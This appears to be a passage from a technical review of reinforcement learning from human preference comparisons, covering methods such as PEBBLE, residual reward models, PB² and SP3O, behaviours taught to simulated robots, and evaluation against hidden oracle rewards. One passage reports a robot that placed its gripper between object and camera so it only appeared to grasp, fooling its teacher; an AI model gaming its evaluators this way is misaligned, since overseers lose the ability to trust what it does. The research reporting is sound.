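Ibarz and colleagues began with recordings of an expert game tester, between three and nine episodes per game. The policy first learned to imitate the expert. It then played the game, and the teacher compared 500 pairs of clips from its play. The researchers fitted the reward network to these comparisons, then trained the policy on the demonstrations again, this time with learned rewards attached. The main loop then ran for 500 rounds of 100,000 steps, with the reward fixed within each round. Between rounds, the teacher compared new clips and the computer refitted the reward. Simulated teachers answered at once, while human answers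 arrived about every 12 rounds.

The reinforcement learning algorithm, deep Q-learning from demonstrations, was off-policy. Its buffer held a million steps of the agent's own play and kept the demonstrations permanently. To avoid outdated rewards, the researchers stored no rewards in the buffer. The current reward network computed them each time the algorithm drew a batch of experience.

The full budget was 6,800 comparisons, or about nine hours of work at the researchers' estimate of 750 per hour. They also tested budgets of 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. In some runs, the computer added 1,000 comparisons without any human work by pairing each early clip of the agent with a clip of the expert and recording the expert's as better.

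The table shows average scores with 6,800 comparisons from a simulated teacher. The last column includes the automatic comparisons.

| Game | Human expert | Comparisons only | Demonstrations and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |
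| Hero | 71,023 | no gain from more comparisons | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |

Demonstrations helped most in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which the researchers had picked because they are hard to explore. Without demonstrations, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, however many comparisons the teacher answered. The agent's 3,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge were well below the expert's score, but the same algorithm reached only 4,640 when trained on the game score itself. Demonstrations also reduced the number of comparisons needed in Q*bert, where the agent did better with demonstrations and the fewest comparisons than with the most comparisons and no demonstrations. A fifth of the recorded demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough for a clear improvement.

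Demonstrations helped less when the expert played badly. In Enduro, a racing game, all the trained agents beat the expert, and imitating the expert held them back. In Breakout, the expert never used the tactic of tunnelling behind the wall of bricks, so automatic comparisons that favoured the expert's clips made the agent worse.

People might instead try to guide exploration through their comparisons, by preferring clips where the agent seems to be heading somewhere useful. The contractors in the study by Ibarz and colleagues apparently did so, which created what the paper calls "reward pits" in the learned reward, where the agent got stuck repeating fruitless behaviour. Demonstrations gave more consistent guidance, but they require somebody who can perform the task, a requirement that preference feedback was supposed to remove.

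### Exploring before the first question

PEBBLE, a 2021 algorithm by Lee and colleagues, needs no demonstrations. The agent first explores on its own, aiming only for variety, so that the first clips the teacher sees show a wide range of behaviour.

The measure of variety is the entropy of the states that the agent visits, $-\mathbb{E}[\log p(s)]$, where $p(s)$ is the probability density of visiting state $s$. Entropy is high when the agent spreads its visits over many different states. Computing $p(s)$ for a body with dozens of measurements is impractical, so PEBBLE uses distances between states instead. At each step, the agent receives the bonus

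$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert,$$

where $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of the current state among all the states in the buffer. If that neighbour is at a distance of 0.1, the bonus is −2.3, and if it is at a distance of 2, the bonus is 0.7. (The program also divides the bonus by a running standard deviation to keep its scale steady.) States lose their bonus as the buffer fills with similar ones, so the agent has to keep finding new ones.

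The full algorithm runs as follows:

1. The agent explores for 10,000 steps with the bonus as its only reward, and the computer stores everything it does.
2. The teacher compares a batch of clip pairs.
3. The computer refits an ensemble of three reward networks.
4. The computer recalculates the reward of every step in the buffer with the new networks.
5. The agent acts and adds experience to the buffer. Meanwhile, an off-policy algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), trains the policy on random batches from the buffer.
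6. After a fixed number of steps, the algorithm returns to step 2.

Recalculating the stored rewards, which Lee and colleagues call relabelling, lets an off-policy algorithm train on a changing reward. In the earlier example, the rewards for all the walker's past kneeling would change from 0.8 to −0.2 at once. Relabelling also makes steps from the initial exploration useful for training the policy, because they receive learned rewards as soon as the first comparisons are in.

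Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, making Cheetah run and making the two-legged Walker and four-legged Quadruped walk. With 1,400 comparisons from a simulated teacher, PEBBLE matched SAC trained directly on the oracle reward in all three. A person would need between 70 minutes and two hours to make that many comparisons at the 3 to 5 seconds each that contractors took in 2017. The researchers also rebuilt the 2017 method with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a newer on-policy algorithm. Even with 2,100 comparisons, this version performed worse than PPO trained on the oracle reward.

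An ablation on Quadruped removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Relabelling improved performance significantly, and adding the initial exploration made learning faster and raised the final return further. Exploration also improved the on-policy method on Quadruped and the walker, so its benefit doesn't depend on the replay buffer.

PEBBLE also matched SAC on six Meta-World tasks, but these took many more comparisons. The researchers tested 2,500 to 10,000 comparisons for four of the tasks, including opening a window and pressing a button. For opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole, they tested 25,000 and 50,000. At the 2017 rate of 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, 50,000 would take a person 42 to 69 hours. When Lee and colleagues taught a robot new behaviours themselves, such as waving a leg, they used at most 200 comparisons.

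### Correcting a rough reward

Engineers often know something about a task even if they can't write a good reward for it. For example, a robot arm that has to unlock a door must first bring its hand to the lock. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, keep such a rough reward as a fixed starting point and use comparisons to learn a correction:

$$\hat r(s, a) = r^0(s, a) + r'(s, a, r^0(s, a)).$$

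Here $r^0$ is the prior reward, which exists before training, and the correction $r'$ is a neural network that takes $r^0$ as one of its inputs. The comparisons train $r'$ through the usual Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the sum of $r^0$ and $r'$. If the prior measures only the distance between hand and lock, it gives the same reward for touching the lock as for turning it, and the correction can add a reward for turning. The correction stays between −1 and 1 at every step, and priors that vary more widely are scaled down so that it can still outweigh them.

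The rest of the algorithm is PEBBLE without its exploration phase, because the prior already gives the agent something to aim for.

On Button-press, a Meta-World task, Cao and colleagues reached a 100% success rate by training a reward network on demonstrations, keeping it fixed, and learning a correction to it. The more obvious approach, fine-tuning the same network with comparisons, stalled at 20%. They traced the failure to the switch between training objectives. As soon as fine-tuning began, the gradients that drive learning fell to almost zero and the network stopped changing. Keeping the demonstration-based reward fixed avoids this switch, though a different fine-tuning procedure might also prevent the problem.

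Cao and colleagues tested three kinds of prior: simple formulas written by hand, reward functions written by the language model GPT-5, and rewards inferred from demonstrations. On Button-press and Door-unlock, agents trained on prior rewards alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, while agents with a learned correction reached 100%. When the prior was multiplied by −1, so that it rewarded the agent for moving away from its goal, the agent with a correction still reached 100% on Button-press, but on Door-unlock it learned more slowly than with PEBBLE.

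GPT-5's rewards worked best on the robot-arm tasks and less well for walking. Its reward for the two-legged walker added up points for speed, posture and height, so standing still at the right height earned half the maximum reward. The comparisons first had to undo this reward for standing still, and the agent learned more slowly than with a prior that only rewarded an upright torso.

Prior rewards help most when feedback is scarce or unreliable. PEBBLE's success rate on Meta-World fell below 60% when the researchers cut each batch of comparisons from 50 to 5. With a handwritten or GPT-5 prior, the success rate stayed at 85% or above. In another test, on Button-press, the simulated teacher gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. A comparison-based method succeeded 16% of the time without a prior and 99% with a handwritten one. At 15% wrong answers, the success rates were 2% and 46%. A small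 study with human volunteers also favoured the method.

The researchers also trained policies in simulation and ran them on a physical robot arm. In the hardest task, picking up a cube and carrying it to a target, PEBBLE never succeeded after 800,000 training steps, while the version with a prior succeeded in 95% of attempts. In a pushing task, the success rates were much closer, at 90% for PEBBLE and 95% for the version with a prior.

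Some of these priors contain information that would be hard to get for a new task. The demonstrations came from an agent trained on the oracle reward, and GPT-5 was given the source code of each environment, although not its reward function. The handwritten formulas are more realistic because they needed only the positions of the hand, the object and the goal, or the angle of the torso.

### Training several agents at once

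In *PB²*, Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) argue that an agent that maximises the current learned reward keeps producing similar clips beyond the start of training. The teacher's answers then refine the reward for behaviour that already scores highly, and the agent can get stuck with a mediocre solution.

PB² trains three agents that share one learned reward, and the teacher compares clips from different agents. One agent, the anchor, simply maximises the learned reward. Each of the others maximises

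$$\hat r(s, a) + \lambda \log q(i \mid s),$$

where $q(i \mid s)$ is the probability that a classifier, seeing only the state $s$, assigns to agent $i$. If all three agents visit a state equally often, the classifier can only guess, and the added term is $\log(1/3) \approx -1.1$. If only agent $i$ goes there, the term is close to 0. The agents therefore do better by going to different places. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.25 for robots and 0.5 for mazes. An agent receives this term only while its return under the learned reward is at least 90% of the anchor's, which stops it from being different for its own sake.

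A changing reward could easily cause the agents to diverge. After each round of comparisons, PB² copies the anchor's networks to the other agents. It also switches off the diversity term for about 5,000 steps so that all the agents can first adapt to the new reward.

In a maze experiment, the first four comparisons led both PB² and QPA, an earlier single-agent method, to favour the upper left of the maze, which was a dead end. By the twelfth comparison, one of the three PB² agents had found a better route. Clips of that route changed the shared reward, and the other two agents followed. The QPA agent was still in the dead end after 20 comparisons.

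The average results are less dramatic. With 20 comparisons in this maze, PB² had an average return of 146, against 111 for QPA and 98 for PEBBLE. With only 8, PB² had the lowest average of the five methods tested. Results varied widely across the five runs of each method.

The gain from PB² was clearer when the teacher's answers were unreliable for similar clips. Driss and colleagues used a simulated teacher that answered at random whenever two clips differed by less than 10% in oracle reward. After 100 comparisons, the two-legged walker reached a return of about 750 with PB², 400 with QPA and 350 with PEBBLE. With a teacher that never erred, PB² and QPA performed about equally well across the locomotion tasks. This suggests that PB² gains mainly by showing pairs that are easier to judge, though Driss and colleagues did not test this with human teachers.

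The researchers also tried replacing the diversity term with an ensemble, giving each agent its own reward network. These agents did hardly better than QPA, because the networks had learned much the same reward and the agents behaved alike. Choosing clip pairs by disagreement also relies on an ensemble, so similarity between the networks may help explain that method's mixed results.

### Learning without a reward network

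SP3O, by Assmus and colleagues, adjusts the policy directly from comparisons, so there is no learned reward to change during training.

In each round, the current policy serves as a fixed reference, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It plays ten episodes, and the computer cuts them into clips of $L$ steps. Several evaluators judge each pair. If a share $\hat p$ of them prefer the first clip, the estimated gap in quality between the clips is

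$$D = \log \frac{\hat p}{1 - \hat p}.$$

For example, if 35 out of 50 evaluators prefer the first clip, $D$ is 0.85. If they split evenly, it is 0. The algorithm then changes the policy to increase the average, over all pairs, of

$$D \, \prod_{k=1}^{L} \frac{\pi_\theta(a^1_k \mid s^1_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^1_k \mid s^1_k)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{prev}}(a^2_k \mid s^2_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^2_k \mid s^2_k)}.$$

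Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$, $\pi_\theta$ is the new policy and $\pi_{\text{prev}}$ is the policy before the latest update. The algorithm makes the actions in the first clip more likely when $D$ is positive and less likely when $D$ is negative. The second set of ratios adjusts for how much the policy has changed since the reference policy produced the clips. SP3O also keeps the ratios close to 1 so that one batch of comparisons can't change the policy too much. After several updates, the new policy becomes the reference and plays new episodes.

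In the preference model of Assmus and colleagues, evaluators also guess what will happen after the clip, which leads to a trade-off in clip length. Suppose evaluators watch $N$ steps per update, and their guesses about the future are off by at most $\nu$. With probability $1 - \delta$, the error in estimating how good a policy is on these clips is at most

$$A + B, \quad \text{with} \quad A = \frac{\sqrt{L \ln(2/\delta)}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{N}} \quad \text{and} \quad B = \nu \, \gamma^{L-1},$$

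where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Longer clips mean fewer clips for the same viewing time, which increases $A$. But they leave less to guesswork, which reduces $B$. If $\gamma = 0.99$, going from 5 to 50 steps makes $A$ about 3.2 times as large, while the factor that multiplies $\nu$ falls from 0.96 to 0.61. Experiments with Half-Cheetah, a runner much like Cheetah, fitted this analysis: the best clip length grew as evaluators watched more steps.

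The researchers compared SP3O with three other methods that use no reward network, all of which compare whole episodes. On Half-Cheetah and two other simulated robots, SP3O did best at the longest episode length with at least one of the clip lengths tested. They did not compare it with PEBBLE or any other method that learns a reward.

SP3O needs far more answers than PEBBLE. Its experiments used 50 simulated answers per pair and 100 rounds of training. With episodes of 1,000 steps and clips of 50 steps, that is about 900 pairs per round and 4.5 million answers per run. PEBBLE's locomotion tasks took 1,400 answers. The tasks and teachers differ, but the gap is far too large for those differences to explain. A reward network trained on old comparisons can score millions of new steps, whereas SP3O needs new comparisons in every round. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits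 only settings where feedback is easy to obtain.

### Behaviour that never appears in a clip

All of these methods depend on the agent to produce the behaviour the teacher wants, because people choose between clips and can't prefer a behaviour that none of them shows.

The SP3O formula makes this limit explicit. It divides by the probability that the reference policy assigns to an action, and the mathematical argument behind it requires the reference policy to have some chance of taking every action the new policy might take. The limit is less obvious with a reward network, because the network gives a number for any behaviour, even though that number is a guess when the behaviour is unlike any clip people have judged so far.

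Results on Enduro show how much can depend on the agent's exploration. With a simulated teacher, Christiano and colleagues' agent scored 0, because it almost never overtook another car by chance. Ibarz and colleagues' agent also learned from comparisons alone, but with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, and it scored 1,600. Human teachers helped Christiano and colleagues' agent learn by rewarding any progress towards passing a car.

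PEBBLE's exploration phase makes useful clips more likely but doesn't guarantee them. Its bonus rewards unfamiliar states one at a time, whereas a backflip is a sequence of movements in the right order. To teach a one-legged robot to backflip, a teacher might have to work in stages, first preferring clips in which the robot leans back and later ones in which it jumps while leaning. The robot still has to perform each stage by chance before the teacher can choose it.

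## Behaviours taught with human feedback alone

Christiano and colleagues taught a one-legged robot to backflip using only human comparisons. The backflip is one of three behaviours in their 2017 paper that the environments' reward functions do not specify, so the researchers had no oracle reward to score them with.

### The backflip

The robot, Hopper, has a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot, connected by three motorised hinges. It moves only in a vertical plane, so it can fall forwards or backwards but not sideways.

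The researchers judged the clips themselves, with the same settings as for ordinary tasks, and made about 900 comparisons in less than an hour. Meanwhile, Hopper gathered about 70 hours of experience in a simulator that ran much faster than real time, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the blog post accompanying the paper. The 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips add up to 45 minutes, or about 1% of that experience. By the end, Hopper could consistently flip backwards, land upright and flip again.

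The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for backflips by hand. In mathematical notation, the code in OpenAI's post is

$$r = \omega \, (1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,p + 0.05\,b).$$

- $\omega$ is the speed at which the torso rotates backwards. It multiplies everything else, so Hopper earns nothing unless it rotates, and rotating forwards normally costs it reward.
- $h$ is the height of the torso, which makes a rotation in the air worth more than one near the ground.
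- $p$ measures how hard the motors drive the movement. For each hinge, the code multiplies the motor command by the speed at which the hinge is turning, then adds up the three products. The sum is positive when the motors mostly push the joints in the direction they are already moving.
- $b$ is the speed at which Hopper travels backwards, which earns a small bonus.

If Hopper rotates backwards at 5 radians per second with its torso at a height of 1, and $p$ and $b$ are both zero, its reward is $5 \times 1.3 = 6.5$. At a height of 2, the reward would be 8. Rotating forwards at the same speed at a height of 1 would give a reward of −6.5.

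Hopper learned to backflip with this reward too, but OpenAI called the result "a lot less elegant" than the backflip taught with comparisons. This may be partly because the formula has no term for landing. A person comparing clips can prefer a clean landing without defining one.

The comparison was informal. The people who judged the elegance of the two backflips had trained both robots, and a more experienced engineer might have written a better formula. The paper had called it unclear how to write a reward for backflips, but the formula shows that it can be done in a few lines, even if it is awkward to do.

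### One leg, and level with traffic

For the second behaviour, the researchers taught Half-Cheetah, which is normally rewarded for speed, to move forward while standing on one leg. This took 800 comparisons and, again, less than an hour.

The third behaviour was driving level with other cars in Enduro, a game that rewards players for overtaking. In the main experiments, contractors had been told to favour clips in which the agent overtook other cars. The new instruction was to avoid both overtaking and being overtaken, though an empty road was also acceptable. After about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play, the agent stayed almost exactly level with other moving cars for what the paper calls a substantial fraction of each episode.

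However, changes in the background disrupted the agent's driving. Enduro's races include snow, fog and darkness. The agent and the reward network both took the screen image as input, so when the weather changed, images of a familiar position on the road could differ from those seen before. The paper doesn't establish whether the agent or the reward network failed.

Matthew Rahtz, a programmer not involved in the original work, later reproduced the Enduro behaviour. The code release, *learning from human preferences*, simplified the method by using a single reward network and choosing pairs at random. Training took about two and a half hours. The teacher compared 500 pairs of clips from a random policy in the first hour, then made more comparisons while the agent practised. Rahtz avoided the problem with the background by adding a time limit that ended the race before the weather changed.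 Rahtz noted that the comparisons covered nearly every position a car could have on the track. The reward network might therefore have memorised the positions without learning the general idea of keeping level.

### Teaching a chosen leg to wave

Lee and colleagues used PEBBLE to teach three behaviours in 2021. A cart learned to swing a pole from 50 comparisons, the four-legged Quadruped learned to wave a front leg from 200, and Hopper learned to backflip from 50. Each of the compared clips lasted one second. A person working at the speed of the 2017 contractors would make 50 comparisons in about three or four minutes.

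Hopper needed 18 times as many comparisons to learn a backflip in 2017 as it did with PEBBLE. PEBBLE's exploration phase and its reuse of old experience probably account for much of the difference, since both made learning faster on benchmark tasks. But the two papers had no common standard for a backflip. Christiano and colleagues described repeated flips with upright landings, while Lee and colleagues reported only that Hopper performed a backflip. If one group stopped training at a rougher flip than the other, we can't use the numbers of comparisons to measure how much more efficient the method became.

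Lee and colleagues also taught variations of the same behaviour, such as waving a different leg or spinning in the opposite direction. These variations are better evidence that the teacher controls the outcome than a single behaviour would be. An agent that explores for variety might start waving a leg on its own, and some movements come easily to a particular body, so a teacher could mistake such a movement for the result of teaching. If the body, algorithm and settings stay the same and only the teacher's answers change, a corresponding change in behaviour must come from the answers or from chance.

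Each successful variation makes chance a less plausible explanation. If Quadruped always ended up waving one leg picked at random, a teacher who asked for a particular leg would get it a quarter of the time. Asking for each leg in turn, in four separate runs, would produce all four requested behaviours only once in 256 attempts. Two requests for opposite directions of spin would both succeed by chance one time in four, so their success is much weaker evidence. Lee and colleagues don't report how many variations they tried or how many failed, so nobody can do this calculation for their experiment.

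The 2017 Enduro results support the same conclusion. In the same game, human teachers trained one agent to overtake cars and another to stay level with them. In both papers, the teacher's answers affected what the agent learned, but the agent didn't necessarily learn everything the teacher wanted. Quadruped could wave the correct leg while standing in a way the teacher disliked. Also, waving the left leg is presumably no harder to teach than waving the right one.

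### What the videos leave open

A video of a backflip is good evidence that the method can produce one, because a robot moving at random would almost never flip over, land upright and do it again. But the 2017 and 2021 papers don't report how often the robots succeeded at their new behaviours, how many training runs failed, or whether the researchers tried other behaviours and gave up on them.

Failed runs matter because reinforcement learning can be unreliable. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* describes Rahtz's reproduction, which took eight months of spare time and about 850 dollars of computing. Near the end, Rahtz repeated a run that had already worked on the simplest task, moving a dot to the centre of a square. Only one of the three new runs with identical settings succeeded. If training a backflip were equally unreliable, a researcher who made five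 attempts would still have an 87% chance of getting at least one good video. Even on ordinary benchmark tasks, Christiano and colleagues' results with human teachers came from single runs, while those with simulated teachers were averages of three or five runs.

In both papers, the authors taught all the new behaviours themselves. They knew how the reward network learns, so they could help it by favouring early movements towards a flip. Someone without that knowledge might mark every early pair as a tie and wait for a real flip. Contractors unfamiliar with the algorithm taught most of the benchmark tasks in 2017, but with written rules for judging the clips.

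The authors then judged whether the agents had succeeded, and neither paper reports using a blind judge. A teacher who has spent an hour choosing between clumsy flips may have lowered their standards to what the robot can do. A teacher can also be fooled. OpenAI's post describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its gripper between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be holding it. A video from that camera would have fooled other viewers too. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

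### Behaviours taught since 2025

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) points out that most preference research on robots uses an oracle reward instead of people because human feedback is expensive. But a few recent papers used people to teach new behaviours.

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) taught three tricks to standard simulated bodies. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025) trained a drone in simulation to fly repeated vertical loops, then flew the policy on a real 220-gram drone. In *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026), two teachers with conflicting wishes trained Half-Cheetah. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that a simulated humanoid learned to jump, a task that *ICPL* (2024) had also used.

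| Work | Behaviour | Teachers | Human feedback | How success was decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kompatscher and colleagues | Half-Cheetah stands up and sits | the authors | 601 preferences, 35 minutes | frames and video |
| Kompatscher and colleagues | Walker does the splits | the authors | 616 preferences, 40 minutes | frames and video |
| Kompatscher and colleagues | Hopper does a double backflip | the authors | 1,032 preferences, 34 minutes | frames and video |
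| Merk and colleagues | drone flies repeated loops | one, who had also written a reward for the task | 1,000 comparisons | the teacher chose the final policy, then a real flight |
| Adikari and colleagues | Half-Cheetah runs fast, or moves calmly | two of the authors | 200 comparisons each, under 30 minutes each | frames showing gait and distance |
| *Extending Test-Time Scaling* | humanoid jumps like a person | one volunteer | choices among videos over about six rounds | votes by 20 people |

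Kompatscher and colleagues' program turns one judgement by the teacher into several preferences, so these preferences are not equivalent to the comparisons in earlier papers. The program groups similar clips and displays them all in a circular chart, and the teacher picks two groups and says which is closer to the goal. For groups of eight and five clips, the program records eight preferences. This is how a teacher could produce 1,032 preferences in 34 minutes, or about one every two seconds. Teachers can also search the chart for a rare clip in which the robot begins to do what they want, instead of waiting for the program to show it.

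Unlike the simulated tricks, the drone's loops were also tested in the real world. A policy that relied on errors in the simulator would probably have failed on the real drone, but this one flew its loops without further training. Using the same settings, Merk and colleagues also taught the drone a vertical figure-of-eight from human preferences, with no hand-written reward, and flew that too. A successful flight shows that the manoeuvre works physically, but not that it looks right to anyone besides the teacher. Policies trained on the hand-written reward also flew the loops.

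As with the backflip, the researchers compared the teacher's choices with a hand-written reward formula. The formula for loops, which the teacher had designed, gives points for speed along a target circle and subtracts points for leaving the vertical plane or giving jerky commands. It scored the teacher's preferred clip higher in only 561 of the 924 pairs without a tie, or 60.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Merk and colleagues conclude that the formula misses qualities such as smoothness and timing. That probably explains part of the mismatch, but the program had selected many of the pairs because its reward networks disagreed about them, and such pairs may be unusually hard to judge. The teacher might also have answered some pairs differently a second time. Without repeated pairs or a second teacher, we can't separate the formula's faults from the teacher's inconsistency.

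The experiment by Adikari and colleagues resembles teaching Quadruped to wave different legs. One teacher preferred fast running, and the other preferred calm movement with little effort. An agent trained only on the first teacher's answers took long, bounding strides, while one trained only on the second's crouched low and covered less ground. The paper's method learns a separate reward from each teacher and trains a set of policies that weigh the two rewards differently. The researchers judged that one of these policies balanced the two styles. They say the experiment shows that the method is feasible with human feedback, but doesn't measure how well non-experts would teach.

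The humanoid was trained differently from the agents in the other experiments. A language model wrote candidate reward functions, the computer trained an agent on each, and a volunteer chose among videos of the results to guide the next round. Some early agents got off the ground simply by lifting their legs, which met the minimal definition of a jump. *ICPL* reports that the volunteer instead chose a humanoid that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs, although it never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before taking off. When 20 people compared the final policy with one trained without human guidance, 17 preferred the final policy.

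The humanoid's jump is the only behaviour in the table that was taught by someone described as a volunteer and judged by people other than the teacher. Elsewhere, researchers have mostly given outside teachers tasks that already had a reward function. *PAWS* (2026) recruited ten non-authors, who each made 50 comparisons per task, but the tasks were pressing a button and opening a door in Meta-World. The five volunteers in the study by Cao and colleagues could see each clip's total reward on the screen to help them with close calls. Kompatscher and colleagues also tested their program on ten reinforcement learning experts, who taught Hopper ordinary forward hopping so that the researchers could score the results with the oracle reward. So there is some evidence that outsiders can teach known tasks and that authors can teach new ones, but very little about outsiders teaching new ones.

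### A stronger test

In a stronger test, the researchers would agree on a written definition of success before training. For the backflip, the definition might require Hopper to leave the ground, rotate backwards once, land on its foot and stay upright for a second. The researchers would run the finished policy from many starting positions and report how often it met the definition. For Enduro, they would report the share of time the car stayed level with other cars, separately for each kind of weather.

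Some behaviours, such as an elegant flip, are hard to define even in this way, so human judges would have to decide whether an agent had learned them. The judges should not be the teachers or know which agent they are watching. Roboticists already use blind comparisons for other purposes. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, describes RoboArena, where people compare fixed policies in double-blind trials and their preferences produce a ranking. For taught behaviours, one of the competing agents could be trained on a hand-written reward and another on randomly shuffled answers, to show how much of the behaviour came from exploration alone. Judges could also watch Quadruped and guess which leg its teacher had asked for. The share of correct guesses would measure the control that Lee and colleagues demonstrated.

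The test would also need several teachers who had no part in building the system, each starting from scratch, with every run counted. If five out of five runs succeeded, the true success rate could still plausibly be as low as 55%, because at that rate five runs in a row would succeed about 5% of the time. If 20 out of 20 succeeded, the lowest plausible rate by the same standard would be 86%.

The extra time and computing are weak reasons to skip repeated runs when a behaviour needs as little feedback as PEBBLE's backflip. At 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, 20 runs of 50 comparisons would take 50 to 83 minutes of judging in total, about as long as Christiano and colleagues spent teaching one backflip in 2017. The teachers would also have to wait while the agents practised, and 20 runs would need more computing than one.

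## Scoring policies against a hidden oracle reward

Testing a taught behaviour properly takes several teachers, many training runs and independent judges. Most researchers avoid this work by choosing a task that already has a reward function and hiding that function from the agent. A program can then use the function to answer the comparisons and grade the finished policy almost instantly.

### How the test works

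The standard test has five steps:

1. The researchers choose a benchmark task and remove its reward from everything the agent and the reward network receive.
2. A simulated teacher answers the comparisons from the oracle reward. In some experiments, people answer instead, following instructions that describe the same goal.
3. The agent trains on the learned reward.
4. The researchers run the finished policy and add up the oracle reward it collects.
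5. They compare this return with that of an agent trained directly on the oracle reward, usually with the same reinforcement learning algorithm.

Speed is the main reason for using simulated teachers. In the B-Pref benchmark, Lee and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times and allowed up to 20,000 comparisons per run on robot-arm tasks. At 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, a person would need 167 to 278 hours to label ten runs of that length for one algorithm on one task.

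A high score shows that the algorithm recovered at least enough of a known reward from comparisons to produce the behaviour that the reward favours. To conclude that the agent does what a person wanted, we also have to assume that the person's preferences come from that reward.

A simulated teacher judges behaviour by the game score, so Ibarz and colleagues list only two possible causes of a low score. Either the learned reward fits the comparisons badly, or the agent fails to maximise it. Human teachers add two more causes. They may answer wrongly, or they may want something other than a high game score, in which case the agent could do exactly what they wanted and still score badly.

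### Normalised return, success rate and interquartile mean

Returns on different tasks have different scales, so B-Pref divides by what ordinary reinforcement learning achieves:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average return when training on comparisons}}{\text{average return when training on the oracle reward}}.$$

Suppose an agent trained on the oracle reward earns a return of 900. An agent that earns 810 after training on 500 comparisons has a normalised return of 0.9, and one that earns 630 after training on 250 comparisons has a normalised return of 0.7. Researchers repeat the calculation for different numbers of comparisons to see how much feedback an algorithm needs.

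The ratio depends on the baseline. If the agent trained on the oracle reward had earned only 600, the same 810 would give a normalised return of 1.35. It also depends on what an agent earns for doing nothing useful. Under the walking reward that Cao and colleagues list for the four-legged Quadruped, a robot that stands upright without moving earns 0.5 per timestep, half the maximum. A normalised return of about 0.5 could therefore come from a robot that never moves. For the two-legged walker, standing still earns only a sixth of the maximum.

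Ratios make even less sense when scores can be negative. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, and 0 means a draw. Ibarz and colleagues' agent scored 19, against 11 for the same algorithm trained on the game score, a ratio of 1.7. If scores were counted up from −21, they would be 40 and 32, a ratio of 1.25. To combine results across games, the researchers rescaled returns so that 0 was the return of a random policy and 1 was the best return in any of their experiments.

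For Meta-World's robot-arm tasks, researchers usually report the success rate, the percentage of episodes in which the robot completes the task. The benchmark supplies a yes-or-no check for each task, typically whether the object ended up within a few centimetres of its target. The simulated teacher instead bases its answers on a graded reward that also gives points for partial progress, such as moving the hand towards a button. The success rate is therefore a slightly more independent measure than the return, though the same people designed the check and the reward.

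Results also vary between runs with identical settings. The interquartile mean limits the influence of unusual runs by dropping the best and worst quarter of runs and averaging the rest. If eight runs have success rates of 0, 60, 80, 90, 90, 100, 100 and 100%, the ordinary mean is 77.5%. The interquartile mean averages only 80, 90, 90 and 100, which gives 90%.

Using the interquartile mean makes comparisons between algorithms more stable, but it can hide failures. If the second run had also scored 0%, the interquartile mean would still be 90%, even though a quarter of the runs had failed completely. Someone who plans to teach a robot only once would want to know that failure rate. B-Pref also gives ordinary means and medians in its supplementary material.

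The comparison also depends on when the policies are scored. In one summary of their Meta-World results, Cao and colleagues compared all methods at the training step when the first method reached 100% success in eight of ten runs. This favours the fastest learner, since a slower method might catch up with more training.

### Keeping the reward hidden

An agent can sometimes work out the task from its environment without learning anything from the comparisons. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues looked for features of their environments that made this possible and changed the environments to remove them.

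Ending an episode when the robot falls over leaks information about the task to the agent. If the learned reward averages 1 per step before it has captured anything about the task, a robot that falls after 50 steps collects 50, while one that stays up for 1,000 steps collects 1,000. The agent therefore learns to stay on its feet without any help from a teacher. To prevent this, the researchers let episodes continue after a fall and added a penalty for falling to the oracle reward, so the agent had to learn from comparisons that falling is bad. In Atari games, they also stopped telling the agent when it lost a life or when a game ended. In every game except Pong, the simulated teacher counted the end of a game as a penalty.

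The hidden reward could also leak through the screen, because Atari games display the score. A reward network that learned to read the score could predict the simulated teacher's answers without learning anything about play. The researchers covered the score with a black rectangle in all seven games. They also hid the count of remaining enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro.

The researchers also removed the penalty for large motor torques, which human teachers can't see, so the final score doesn't measure whether the robot strains its motors.

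These precautions can change the task. Ibarz and colleagues used the same ones for Atari, and their agents never learned to bring the submarine in Seaquest up for air. Running out of air ends the game, but the penalty was small, and an agent that stayed underwater had more time to shoot enemies. The agent trained with demonstrations and simulated comparisons scored 500, against 12,400 for the same algorithm trained on the game score. Comparisons also failed to convey how many more points the game gives for rescuing divers than for shooting. In another case, the researchers covered the on-screen score slightly differently in the demonstrations than in the agent's own view, which reduced the agent's scores to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations.

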